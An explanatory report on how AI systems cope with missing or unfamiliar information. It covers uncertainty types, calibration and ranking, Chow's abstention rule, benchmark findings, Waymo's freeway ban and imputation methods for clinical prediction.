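# AI systems that do not know what they are missing: incomplete data, unfamiliar situations and operator trust

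## What it means for an AI system to lack information

An AI system lacks information when its input and what it learned in training do not determine the answer someone wants. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) includes the example of a dog owner who asks a chatbot how much prednisone to give. The owner says the vet prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram but does not state the dog's weight. A 4 kg dog needs 20 mg and a 40 kg dog needs 200 mg, so the question has no single answer without the weight. A system can point this out or assume a weight and give a dose.

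Statisticians, machine-learning researchers and engineers have studied such gaps under names such as missing data, uncertainty quantification, novelty detection and abstention. Much of the work concerns the operator, the person who uses an AI system's output or supervises its actions, and who can overrule it. An operator who sees only the printed number cannot tell that the system assumed the weight.

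### Four kinds of missing information

Suppose the clinic's software reads a dog's record and prints a dose, but nobody has filled in the dog's weight. The record then has a missing value, an entry that the input should contain but does not. The designers gave weight its own field, so a program can find the gap by checking for a blank. A common fix is imputation, filling in the missing value with an estimate before making a prediction. Torres Torres, Hart and Emery, in *The Dstl Biscuit Book*, a primer from the British defence laboratory Dstl, list means and medians as possible substitutes and warn that they may affect the results. If the software fills in the clinic's average weight of 20 kg, it prints a dose of 100 mg, five times too much for a 4 kg terrier.

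The owner's message to the chatbot is an underspecified question, meaning that its wording and context do not determine a single answer. It has no blank field to mark what is missing, so the system has to infer from the words "per kilogram" that the weight matters and then detect that the message does not give it. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) point out in *Position* that a table has a finite number of columns that can be empty, while the context that might affect the answer to a free-text question is unlimited. For example, someone who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out may not realise that the answer depends on the country. Kirchhof and colleagues argue that more training does not solve this problem, because the gap arises when the user asks the question.

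Now suppose the owner gives the weight, 12 kg, and asks whether the dog can take prednisone alongside a drug that came on the market last month. The question is complete, and a vet could look up the answer, but the model never learned it because its training data ended before the answer was published. The model can also lack older facts if its training text mentioned them rarely or not at all.

Finally, suppose the patient is a fox from a wildlife shelter, which the receptionist has entered as a 6 kg dog because that was the closest option on the form. Every field is full and every value is plausible. But the software learned from records of pet dogs, so the fox is an out-of-distribution input, meaning it comes from a different source or population than the training data. Kläs (2018), in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning*, gives the example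 of a traffic-sign recogniser tested on German signs and then used on American roads.

An older classification by Kläs has three headings: model fit (the errors a model makes even in good conditions), data quality (poor inputs) and scope compliance (how likely the model is to be working on the kind of case it was built for). The blank weight falls under data quality and the fox under scope compliance. The owner's question fits less well, probably because Kläs was writing about components that read sensors, which have no user phrasing a request. In practice, the four cases differ in their remedies. Someone can weigh the dog, ask the owner, consult a current drug reference or call a vet who treats foxes, but each of these steps does little for the other three cases.

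### Why a trained model answers anyway

Engineers do not write the rules of a trained model one by one. They choose a general form of function with many adjustable numbers, and an algorithm sets those numbers from examples. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, set out the standard case, called supervised learning. The training data are N pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), for instance a dog's record and the dose that a vet chose. A loss function ℓ measures how far the output of a candidate function h lies from the right one, and the algorithm looks for a function with a low average loss on the examples:

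R(h) = (1/N) · Σᵢ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The software then applies the function it has learned to new records, and the function returns an output for every input in the right format. If the function multiplies weight by a learned number, it uses whatever value is in the weight field, including a zero that the database entered in place of a blank. And if every training example pairs a record with a dose, the model has not been trained on any case where the right output was no dose at all.

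The same holds for systems that report how confident they are. An image classifier usually converts its internal scores into percentages that add up to 100 across a fixed list of labels, so it assigns one of those labels even to a picture of something that is not on the list. The percentage can be high even when the label is wrong. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reproduce two photographs that the network EfficientNet misidentified, one as a typewriter keyboard with 83.14% certainty and the other as a stone wall with 87.63%.

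A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. The software picks a token, appends it and repeats the step. This produces a continuation of the owner's question whether or not the question includes the dog's weight. The continuation may be a dose or a request for the weight, and training determines which is more likely. A model that writes out its reasoning first has more chances to detect the omission, but the basic procedure contains no separate check that the question is complete. Developers have to train the model to check for missing information or build a check around it.

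### Uncertainty that more data could remove, and uncertainty that it could not

Researchers commonly distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the process itself, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge about that process. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about both. They can look up the word in a dictionary, but no available information would tell them how the coin will land.

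The usual way to measure the two parts uses entropy, written H, which expresses in bits how unpredictable an outcome is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. If Y is the outcome and θ stands for the unknown facts about the process, then

H(Y) = E[H(Y | θ)] + I(Y; θ)

The term E[H(Y | θ)] is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, for someone who knew θ, and it counts as aleatoric. The term I(Y; θ), called mutual information, is the amount by which learning θ would reduce the uncertainty, and it counts as epistemic. A coin known to be fair has 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty and 0 bits of epistemic uncertainty. A trick coin that has either two heads or two tails, with equal odds, has 0 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty, and a single toss reveals which coin it is. Before that toss, the probability of heads is 50% for both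 the fair coin and the trick coin, so a probability alone does not show which kind of uncertainty lies behind it. Kirchhof and colleagues describe another school of thought, which measures epistemic uncertainty by how many explanations remain possible. By that measure, the trick coin has almost no epistemic uncertainty, since only two explanations are left.

The dog's weight is a hard case for any such division. If the system must answer the message as it stands, the uncertainty about the dose looks aleatoric, because training on every veterinary record in existence would still not reveal whether this dog weighs 4 kg or 40 kg. If the system may reply with a question, the same uncertainty looks epistemic, because one short answer would remove it. Kirchhof and colleagues describe this reversal for chatbots, where the uncertainty can be called epistemic while the system keeps asking and aleatoric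 once it stops. Something similar happens with classifiers. In an example from Hüllermeier and Waegeman, two classes overlap when the data record a single feature but can be separated when a second is added. *JUCAL* (2026) likewise treats measuring additional features as a practical way to reduce aleatoric uncertainty. Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), writing for engineers in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it and aleatory if not.

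Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the common definition of epistemic uncertainty, as the part that vanishes with more training data, contradicts the common measure of it, mutual information. The proof uses two regions, with all the training data coming from the first. A hidden fact, as likely to be true as false, determines the answer in the second region and has no effect on the first. For a query in the second region, mutual information classes all the uncertainty as epistemic, yet more data from the first region would not reduce it. One observation from the second region would remove it completely. Young proposes splitting epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would reduce and a part that only data from a different source would reduce.

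The construction is extreme, since real training data often contain a few unusual cases. Young shows that these cases help only slowly, and that the amount of data needed is inversely proportional to how common they are. If foxes make up one in 10,000 of a clinic's patients, a random sample of 1,000 records has about a 90% chance of containing none. Whether uncertainty is reducible thus depends on what somebody could still observe, such as more records of the same kind, another measurement of this patient, a reply from the owner or data from somewhere new.

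### Abstention, self-assessment and calibration

Abstention means declining to give a definite answer, whether by saying so, asking for more information or passing the case on. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention in language models, gives three grounds for it: the question may be unanswerable, the model's confidence in its own answer may be too low, or answering may conflict with human values, as with harmful requests. The first applies to the dose for a dog of unknown weight, which no system can give. The question about the new drug has an answer, but whether a system should attempt it depends on what that system has learned.

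The second ground requires self-assessment, meaning that the system must estimate whether it will get a given case right. This is a separate task from answering and can require different information. Kläs observes that a photograph's low resolution signals that a system may misidentify the object in it, although it does not help the system identify the object. Training for accuracy tends to discard such signals, so Kläs suggests modelling the answer and its uncertainty separately, or training one model for both goals.

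In the debate about whether AI systems know their limits, "self-awareness" means estimating one's own competence and does not imply consciousness. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) use the word more broadly in *AwarenessBench*, where it also covers whether a language model recognises its own writing and whether it names the same favourite ice cream when asked ten times. Only their "knowledge boundary" test matches the narrow sense. The model answers a question and then states whether it thinks it can solve it, and the score is the share of questions on which this self-assessment matches whether the answer was correct. A model that always replies yes gets a score equal to its accuracy, so a strong model could score well without any ability to identify its own mistakes.

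Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right. If a calibrated system attaches 90% confidence to each of 100 answers, about 90 of them are correct. A standard measure, which Li and colleagues also use, is the expected calibration error. It sorts k answers into bins Bₘ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

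ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / k) · |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

If only 70 of those 100 answers are right, the error is 0.20. A low error is not enough for an operator who has to decide which answers to check. A system that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every case is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not show which answers are wrong. To tell them apart, the operator needs a score that ranks cases. The usual measure of how well a score does this is the AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case (here, a task the system gets right) above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

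*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) tested models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families on 1,140 Python programming tasks. The models estimated their probability of success on each task before attempting it, then did the tasks in a separate run. All of them overestimated their success rate, but most still did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they could solve from those they could not. The experiment used models from 2025 or earlier and left out reasoning models, which can solve such a task in hidden text before they state an estimate.

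### The two claims, as DARPA put them in 2019

This report examines two claims, that an AI system which cannot notice gaps in its information is of limited value, and that its operators' trust depends on its noticing them. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, made a version of each claim when it announced two programmes within two weeks of each other in early 2019.

DARPA announced SAIL-ON, a programme on open-world novelty, in *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019). According to the agency, existing systems "become ineffective" when something significant and unexpected happens, and keep applying outmoded techniques until somebody retrains them. The programme manager, Ted Senator, gave the example of chess rules changing mid-game, so that the board grows or rooks start to move like bishops. Developers of self-driving cars had dealt with rare events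 by collecting data over tens of millions of miles of driving, which Senator thought impractical for military vehicles that travel off-road in hostile territory. The formal call for proposals, DARPA's *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), defined novelty as situations that violate implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, the environment or their interactions, and called it "essential" for military AI to be aware of them. Senator listed four steps that systems should take: recognise that the world has changed, characterise the change, adapt the response and update the model of the world.

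On 31 January 2019, DARPA announced a programme on competency-aware machine learning (CAML). DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019) compares people and machines to a team, in which trust depends partly on knowing what each member can do. According to DARPA, machines' "lack of awareness of their own competence" and their inability to communicate it "reduces trust and undermines team effectiveness". The solicitation, *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML)*, asked for systems that are "self-aware of competency" and know the conditions under which they learned their abilities. Without this self-awareness, users have to predict a system's competence from conventional testing, which DARPA considered increasingly unrealistic for end users as systems and their surroundings grow more complex. Four companies received contracts worth $20.9 million in total.

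Jiangying Zhou, who managed the programme, illustrated the idea with a passenger choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One car reports that in such conditions it distinguishes people from objects with 90% accuracy and has done so more than 1,000 times. The other reports 99% accuracy from fewer than 100 occasions. The percentages estimate how well each car will do, and the counts indicate how much evidence supports those estimates. Zhou said the passenger's choice would be an informed one, but did not say which car to take.

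## How much a system is worth if it cannot tell when it is likely to be wrong

DARPA's announcements asserted that AI systems become ineffective when something unexpected happens, but gave no estimate of how much value a system loses by failing to notice. The argument for the claim has four premises:

1. Some of the cases that a system meets in use will lack information or be unlike its training data.
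2. The system makes more errors on these cases than on others.
3. Its errors look like its correct answers, so the operator cannot pick them out.
4. The errors can cost more than the system gains on all its other cases.

When all four hold, the operator may be better off without the system. When the errors do too little harm for that, the system is still worth having, but it may be worth less than one that could flag its likely errors. "Of limited value" could describe either case, and which one applies depends on how often the system errs and how much harm each error does.

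### How often such cases arise and how systems handle them

Some tasks contain no such cases. A chess program, for example, sees the whole board and plays by fixed rules. A service open to the public handles so many cases that it will almost certainly meet rare ones. If one case in 10,000 is unlike the training data, a system that handles 50,000 cases has a 99.3% chance of meeting at least one.

A system that guesses a dog's weight will get the drug dose right only by luck, but unfamiliar conditions do not always cause much trouble. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as web browsers and databases. They made the tools fail 20% of the time in one condition, changed the format of the data the tools returned in another, and reworded the instructions without changing their meaning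 in a third. Most models kept nearly all their accuracy when tools failed or formats changed. Many lost more when only the wording changed, which a person would hardly notice. The agents may have coped with failed tools because a failed tool usually returns an error message.

Systems also make errors on questions that include all the information needed to answer them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They would probably do better on everyday questions of this kind, because the Google researchers built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong.

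About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. A perfect detector of missing information would miss most of these errors. The case for a system's value therefore has to rest on how well it can tell when it is likely to be wrong, which involves more than noticing missing information.

### Errors that look like correct answers

Kelly and colleagues ran every question six times on each model, and 5,823 of the 58,752 runs failed. In 95% of the failures the model gave a wrong answer, and most of the rest were refusals or responses that hit a length limit. Models declined to give a definite answer in only 4% of the wrong responses. A language model acting as judge classed 40% of the failures it reviewed as near misses, such as a count that was off by one, and a second judge put the figure at 32%.

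Anthropic's models hedged or offered alternatives on 39% of the questions they failed, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. But the researchers did not label either behaviour in the correct answers, so a hedge may be a sign of error or just a habit.

On this test, judging how hard a question seemed would have misled an operator trying to anticipate the models' errors. The human testers did best on questions about images, where the models did worst, and across 19 types of question the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64.

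A model's record on similar questions is only slightly more useful. The test groups its questions into families of four, which require the same skill but differ in names, layout or other details. When one of the 12 best models failed somewhere in a family, it usually failed on one version and solved the other three on all six tries. Kelly and colleagues therefore also used a stricter measure, the probability that a model gets all 16 answers right when it tries each of the four versions four times. The five best models averaged 85.8% on it, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points on the stricter measure.

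Some of this drop comes from compounding, since one error in 16 tries fails a family. But if GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were random, its single-try accuracy of 97.8% means it would get all 16 tries right only about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70). It actually did so 92.4% of the time, because its errors cluster on a few questions that it gets wrong almost every time. An operator who knew which questions those were could avoid nearly all its errors.

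Asking a model the same question several times is a partial remedy, because comparing the answers can expose an unstable answer but not an error that the model repeats. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the stricter measure came from questions that a model failed on all six tries, and the other half from questions that it sometimes got right. Asking a second model is also of limited help, because different models tended to fail on the same questions. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version.

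### Chow's rule

How much these errors matter depends on what they cost. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs c points and abstaining earns 0. If p is the probability that the system's answer to a particular case is right, the expected score from answering is

p · 1 − (1 − p) · c

Answering is better than abstaining when this is greater than 0. Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + c) > c, so the system should answer only when

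p > c / (1 + c)

This is a simple form of Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who studied when a machine that reads printed characters should reject one instead of guessing. If a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains (c = 1), the threshold is 50%. It rises to 90% at c = 9 and 99% at c = 99. Benchmarks that do not penalise wrong answers have c = 0, so the threshold is 0 and guessing is always better than not answering.

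The rule applies when abstaining carries no penalty. If abstaining carries a penalty of d points, perhaps because a person then has to spend time on the case, the threshold falls to (c − d)/(1 + c). In both versions, p is the probability for the case at hand, and a system's average accuracy is a poor substitute for it.

### A worked example with 1,000 cases

Suppose the clinic's dosing software receives 1,000 records. For 900 routine records, it gives the right dose 98% of the time. The other 100 are incomplete or come from unusual animals, and on those it is right 40% of the time. Its average accuracy is 92.2%, which does not show the difference between the two groups. The table compares three policies at two values of c.

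| Policy | Right | Wrong | Score at c = 9 | Score at c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer all 1,000 cases | 922 | 78 | 220 | 883 |
| Abstain on the 100 hard cases | 882 | 18 | 720 | 873 |
| Abstain on 100 random cases (average) | 829.8 | 70.2 | 198 | 794.7 |

Abstaining raises a system's score only if it abstains on the right cases. At c = 9, the system gains 40 points on the hard cases and loses 540, so abstaining on them raises its score by 500. Abstaining on 100 random cases lowers the score, because on average 90 of them are routine.

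At c = 0.5, answering the same hard cases gains 40 points and loses 30. Answering everything therefore scores 883, against 873 for declining the hard cases, so the ability to recognise them adds nothing. The two policies tie at c = 2/3, where Chow's threshold is exactly 40%.

The fourth premise, that the errors can outweigh the gains from all the correct answers, holds only when the penalty per error, c, is much higher. Answering all 1,000 cases scores 922 − 78c, which drops below zero once c exceeds about 11.8. At c = 20 it scores −638, while abstaining on the hard cases scores 522. When c is between about 11.8 and 49, the clinic should switch the software off unless something can identify the hard cases. Above 49, even the routine cases lose points on average, so identifying the hard ones no longer makes the software worth using.

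The detector does not have to be very good to be useful. At c = 9, each abstention on a hard case gains 5 points on average, and each abstention on a routine case loses 0.8. A detector that catches 70 of the hard cases and wrongly flags 90 routine ones would raise the score from 220 to 498.

The example gives every error the same cost, but real errors rarely cost the same. In one test, Rabanser and colleagues had agents handle simulated airline customer service, and the most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds. Most violations were of low or moderate severity, but the researchers warn that a rare one, such as exposing a customer's data, can be very costly. If the expensive errors occur mostly in the hard cases, using a single average cost understates what a detector is worth.

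### Ranking and the risk-coverage curve

Real cases seldom fall into two neat groups. In selective classification, a system attaches a score s to each answer and abstains whenever the score is below a threshold t. Two quantities describe the result:

coverage(t) = (cases with s ≥ t) / (all cases)

selective risk(t) = (wrong answers with s ≥ t) / (cases with s ≥ t)

Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among them. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every threshold. In the dosing example, the selective risk is 7.8% at full coverage. If the score separates routine cases from hard ones, the risk falls to 2% at 90% coverage. If the score is unrelated to correctness, the risk stays at about 7.8%, and the clinic gives up answers without making the remaining ones safer. With a perfect score, the risk would be zero up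 to a coverage of 92.2%, the share of cases the software gets right.

The shape of the curve depends only on how the scores rank the cases, not on whether they are calibrated. Suppose the software assigns 92.2% confidence to every dose. It is perfectly calibrated over the 1,000 cases, but at c = 9 every case clears the 90% threshold, so the software answers them all and scores 220.

Now suppose the software reports 60% confidence for every routine case and 50% for every hard one. These figures are badly calibrated, and Chow's rule would make it abstain every time and score 0. But a clinic that has graded a few hundred past doses can see that those marked 60% are nearly always right, while most of those marked 50% are wrong. It can then set the threshold at 55%, which raises the score to 720. This repair is impossible for the software that always reports 92.2%, because its figures don't show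 which doses to doubt.

Chow's rule therefore needs both good calibration and good ranking, but poor calibration is usually easier to fix. Anyone with enough graded cases can convert scores into realistic probabilities, whereas better ranking requires new information about each case. The graded cases also have to resemble the new ones, so a threshold that the clinic set using dogs may be wrong for foxes.

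### Whether agents' confidence predicts their success

Rabanser and colleagues measured calibration and ranking separately. They gave agents 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that involves web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, the customer-service simulation. The agents attempted each task five times and rated their own confidence after finishing. The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and dated from early 2024 to mid-2026. The most recent were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7.

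Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Ranking, measured by AUROC, had generally improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. So on GAIA, the agents were getting better at estimating how often they succeed but not at identifying their failures.

The τ-bench result is tentative because it rests on only 26 tasks. The original set had 50, but other researchers had found errors in 24, including wrong answer keys. Rabanser and colleagues found that the agents' confidence looked much better on the corrected set than on the full one, because a wrong answer key makes a justifiably confident agent look overconfident. The results also depend on asking an agent for its confidence after the task, and other ways of obtaining a score could rank the cases better.

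The researchers summarise the combined quality of an agent's confidence with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and outcome (1 for a success, 0 for a failure). In this form, a lower score is better. In the dosing example, software that always reports 92.2% scores 0.072, while software that reports 98% for routine cases and 40% for hard ones scores 0.042. At c = 9, that difference of 0.03 is worth 500 points, so a small improvement in the Brier score can have a large practical effect when errors are heavily penalised.

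Rabanser and colleagues write that agents that do well on average "offer limited value if users cannot anticipate their successes or failures". They also prefer foreseeable failures to rarer, unexpected ones, which is too strong as a general rule. At c = 9, software with no self-assessment would match the self-assessing software's 720 points if its accuracy rose from 92.2% to 97.2%, and at 99% it would score 900. Accuracy can thus substitute for self-assessment, and a developer who can improve one more easily than the other has good reason to start there.

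### Answers that are cheap to check

Self-assessment is also worth less when somebody can check each answer before acting on it. Suppose each check deducts k points and always catches an error, so the operator can discard the wrong answers without losing c points for each. Checking all 1,000 doses then yields 922 − 1,000k points. If k is 0.01, the total is 912, and flawless self-assessment could add only 10 points by making the checks unnecessary. At c = 9, checking everything beats abstaining on the hard cases as long as a check deducts less than about a fifth of what a right answer earns.

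For example, on 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, found with Anthropic's AI, Claude, consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. No person could read it in a reasonable time, but the Lean community certified it the next day. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) cites as grounds that dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had accepted the proof.

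Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check on servers at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and a second, independently written checker found no errors in any of the nearly 1.5 million declarations that the theorems depend on. Claude's confidence in its proof had no effect on these checks or their results. Some months earlier, the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) had credited Lean with allowing researchers to trust what AI generates.

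However, a proof checker establishes only that a proof supports the statement someone wrote down. People still have to check that this is the statement they meant. For the Riemann hypothesis this was manageable, because Lean's shared library already contained a statement that experts had vetted, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. The dosing software has no such safeguard. A checker could confirm that 5 mg/kg times 20 kg is 100 mg, but it would not reveal that nobody had weighed the dog.

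A proof can also be easy to check but hard to understand. Rubinstein's guide to the proof for human readers had reached 265 pages by 22 November, and it still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. Someone who wants to extend the method probably needs such a guide, but it is unnecessary for someone who only needs to know that the theorem is true.

### Waymo's crash record and the freeway closures

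Waymo's driverless taxis are useful overall but still fail in particular situations. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. An independent analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found that the cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024.

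On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) found that the company's driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo said that the Route 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions, and it paused freeway rides in its other markets too.

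The crash record and the order are consistent. Waymo's comparison uses human crash rates that exclude freeways, and a car that enters a closure without hitting anything is not counted as a crash. Even if freeway closures were included, they might be too rare to change the average much. A passenger on a city street could reasonably rely on the record, but it is weak evidence of how the car will handle a closed freeway.

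Waymo's cars had failed this way before. The company paused freeway rides in May 2026, and in June it filed a recall report describing more than a dozen cases of its cars entering closed work zones. It resumed the rides later in the year, but the DMV concluded that the earlier corrections had not solved the problem. The cars may have failed to detect the closure on Route 101, or they may have detected it and responded wrongly. For the DMV to lift the ban, Waymo has to prove that its system can reliably detect construction zones and other hazards and respond to them.

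The DMV imposed a form of abstention from outside by restricting where the cars may drive. Most of the service survived, because the cars continued to carry passengers on ordinary streets. A system that cannot recognise which situations it handles badly may therefore still be very valuable if people can keep it out of them. But the restriction is crude, because it rules out every freeway trip to prevent errors at closures and police operations, which presumably affect only a small share of trips. The DMV also imposed it only after repeated incidents had shown where it was needed.

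A car that reliably recognised these situations could keep most of its freeway trips and turn down the rest. It would have to recognise them early, because stopping in a live lane is itself hazardous. If the car learns of a closure several miles ahead, it can take an exit.

### When "limited value" holds

In its strong form, the claim is that an operator would do better without a system that cannot flag its likely errors. If a is the system's average accuracy, answering every case has a negative expected score when

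c > a / (1 − a)

For the strong claim to hold for the dosing software, the harm from an error would have to be more than 11.8 times the benefit of a right answer. At 99% accuracy it would have to be more than 99 times the benefit, and at 99.9% more than 999 times. As systems become more accurate, the strong claim therefore applies to fewer uses, mainly those in which a single error can be disastrous. The weaker claim, that the system is worth less than it could be, holds if there is a recognisable group of cases on which the system's accuracy is below Chow's threshold.

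Both forms of the claim assume that errors take effect before anyone catches them, so the claim can hold for a system in one job and not in another. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to a programmer who reviews its work, but unacceptable when nobody does. A programmer who approves everything without checking it gets no protection from the review.

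A system can recognise its likely errors only if something distinguishes them from other cases before it acts, such as a blank field, an input unlike the training data or a low score inside the model. If no such signal exists, the developer has to improve the system's accuracy, add a check or give it a narrower job.

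## Missing values in the data a system receives

Blank fields are easy to detect, but it is harder to tell which ones matter. *Alert-List Concordance for Evaluating Imputation Strategies in ICU Sepsis Prediction* (Siddappa, Raju and colleagues, 2026) uses hourly records of 40,336 intensive-care patients, in which 71.9% of the values are missing. Of the 26 laboratory tests, 25 had no result in more than 90% of the hours. Few of these blanks are likely to be mistakes, since hospitals don't draw blood for every test every hour. Software that raised an alarm for every blank would therefore do so almost constantly.

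### Rubin's three cases

The usual classification of missing values goes back to Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), which set out when a statistician may ignore the process that caused the gaps. Let O be the recorded values, U the values that should have been recorded but were not, and M a list with a 1 for each missing value and a 0 for each recorded one. The classification has three cases, which differ in what the probability of M depends on. *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data* (Digitale, Franzon and colleagues, 2025) gives a clinical example of each.

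- Missing completely at random: P(M | O, U) = P(M). A laboratory technician forgets to record a result, for reasons unrelated to the patient.
- Missing at random: P(M | O, U) = P(M | O). Whether staff record a patient's height is related to the patient's weight and sex, both of which are in the record.
- Missing not at random: the probability depends on U even after taking O into account. A doctor does not order a lactate test because they expect the result to be normal.

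The name "missing at random" is misleading, because the blanks can follow a strong pattern as long as the recorded values explain it. The lactate result would be missing at random if the doctor's expectation rested entirely on recorded values such as pulse and temperature. It would be "missing not at random" if the doctor also noticed something that was never recorded, such as how comfortably the patient was talking. Nobody can tell which is the case from the records alone, because that would require the results of tests that nobody ran.

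### Predicting for one patient

Rubin's cases matter most for inference, estimating a relationship in a population, such as how strongly lactate is associated with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A researcher doing inference has thousands of records and plenty of time, and knows who developed sepsis. Statisticians usually recommend multiple imputation, which draws several plausible values for each blank, repeats the analysis on each completed dataset and pools the results. Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*, point out that these draws have to take the outcome into account. Software at the bedside has to handle a patient's missing values immediately, before anyone knows the outcome.

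The pattern of gaps can also differ between training and use. Developers may train a model on records completed later, while the ward has only the results available at 3 am. Tsvetanova and colleagues compared combinations of methods for handling missing values, using simulations and data on lung surgery. Several common combinations gave biased estimates of how well the model would perform. The researchers concluded that if a model will run with gaps, developers should build and test it with the same imputation method it will use on the ward.

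In one respect, prediction is easier than inference. Its target is the best estimate of the outcome Y from whatever is available. Judged by average squared error, that is

f(o, m) = E[Y | O = o, M = m]

For sepsis, this is the share of patients who have it among all those with the same recorded values and the same blanks. Calculating this share requires neither the missing values nor the reasons they are missing, so developers can estimate it from past patients whichever of Rubin's cases applies. In *Prediction with Missing Data*, Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026) use this to explain why methods that give biased results in inference can still predict well. The estimate is difficult in practice because there are so many patterns of missing values. According to *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* (2021), d inputs have 2ᵈ possible patterns. For 26 laboratory tests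 that is about 67 million, most of which will never occur in the training data.

### A missing lactate test

Suppose a hospital treats patients for sepsis when the estimated risk is at least 20%. One patient has no result for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen. Given the rest of the record and the fact that nobody ordered the test, the result would be normal with probability 0.7, which means a 5% risk of sepsis. It would be high with probability 0.3, which means a 50% risk. The expected risk is

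0.7 · 5% + 0.3 · 50% = 18.5%

This is just below the threshold. Software that fills in "normal", the most common result, reports 5%.

Filling in an average can go wrong in the same way. If a normal lactate result is 1 mmol/L and a high one is 4 mmol/L, the expected value for this patient is 1.9. That is just under the usual upper limit of 2, so a model that only checks whether lactate is above the limit again reports 5%. *Minimax rate of consistency for linear models with missing values* (2022) shows that in a linear model, filling in the value expected from the recorded data and the pattern of blanks gives the best prediction. If the risk rose in a straight line from 5% at 1 mmol/L to 50% at 4 mmol/L, it would be 18.5% at 1.9. The substitution fails here because the risk jumps at the limit.

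The table shows what four methods do with this patient's record.

| Method | What the model receives | What it reports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single filled-in value | "Normal" or an average, in place of a measurement | 5% | Hides the gap |
| Multiple imputation | 100 copies of the record, about 70 with a normal result and 30 with a high one | An average of about 18.5%, or a range from 5% to 50% | Needs realistic odds for the missing value |
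| Missingness indicator | A placeholder value, plus an extra input set to 1 for "missing" | About 18.5%, learned from similar patients without a result | Fails when ordering habits change |
| Model that accepts gaps | The blank itself | About 18.5%, learned in the same way | Fails when ordering habits change |

Models that accept missing values are usually built from decision trees. At each split, the training algorithm learns which branch to follow when a value is missing. These models, like those that use indicators, learn directly from how patients without a lactate result fared, so nobody has to guess the result.

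### How the methods compare in tests

Digitale and colleagues built a complete dataset from the records of 886 children on ventilators, then deleted values from it to create 300 incomplete versions. Filling each blank with the patient's last recorded value generally gave better predictions than the other imputation methods, though by only 1.28% on average. Performance depended more on how much data was missing than on which of Rubin's cases applied. The researchers had filled gaps in the original dataset partly by interpolating between neighbouring measurements, which may have favoured carrying values forward.

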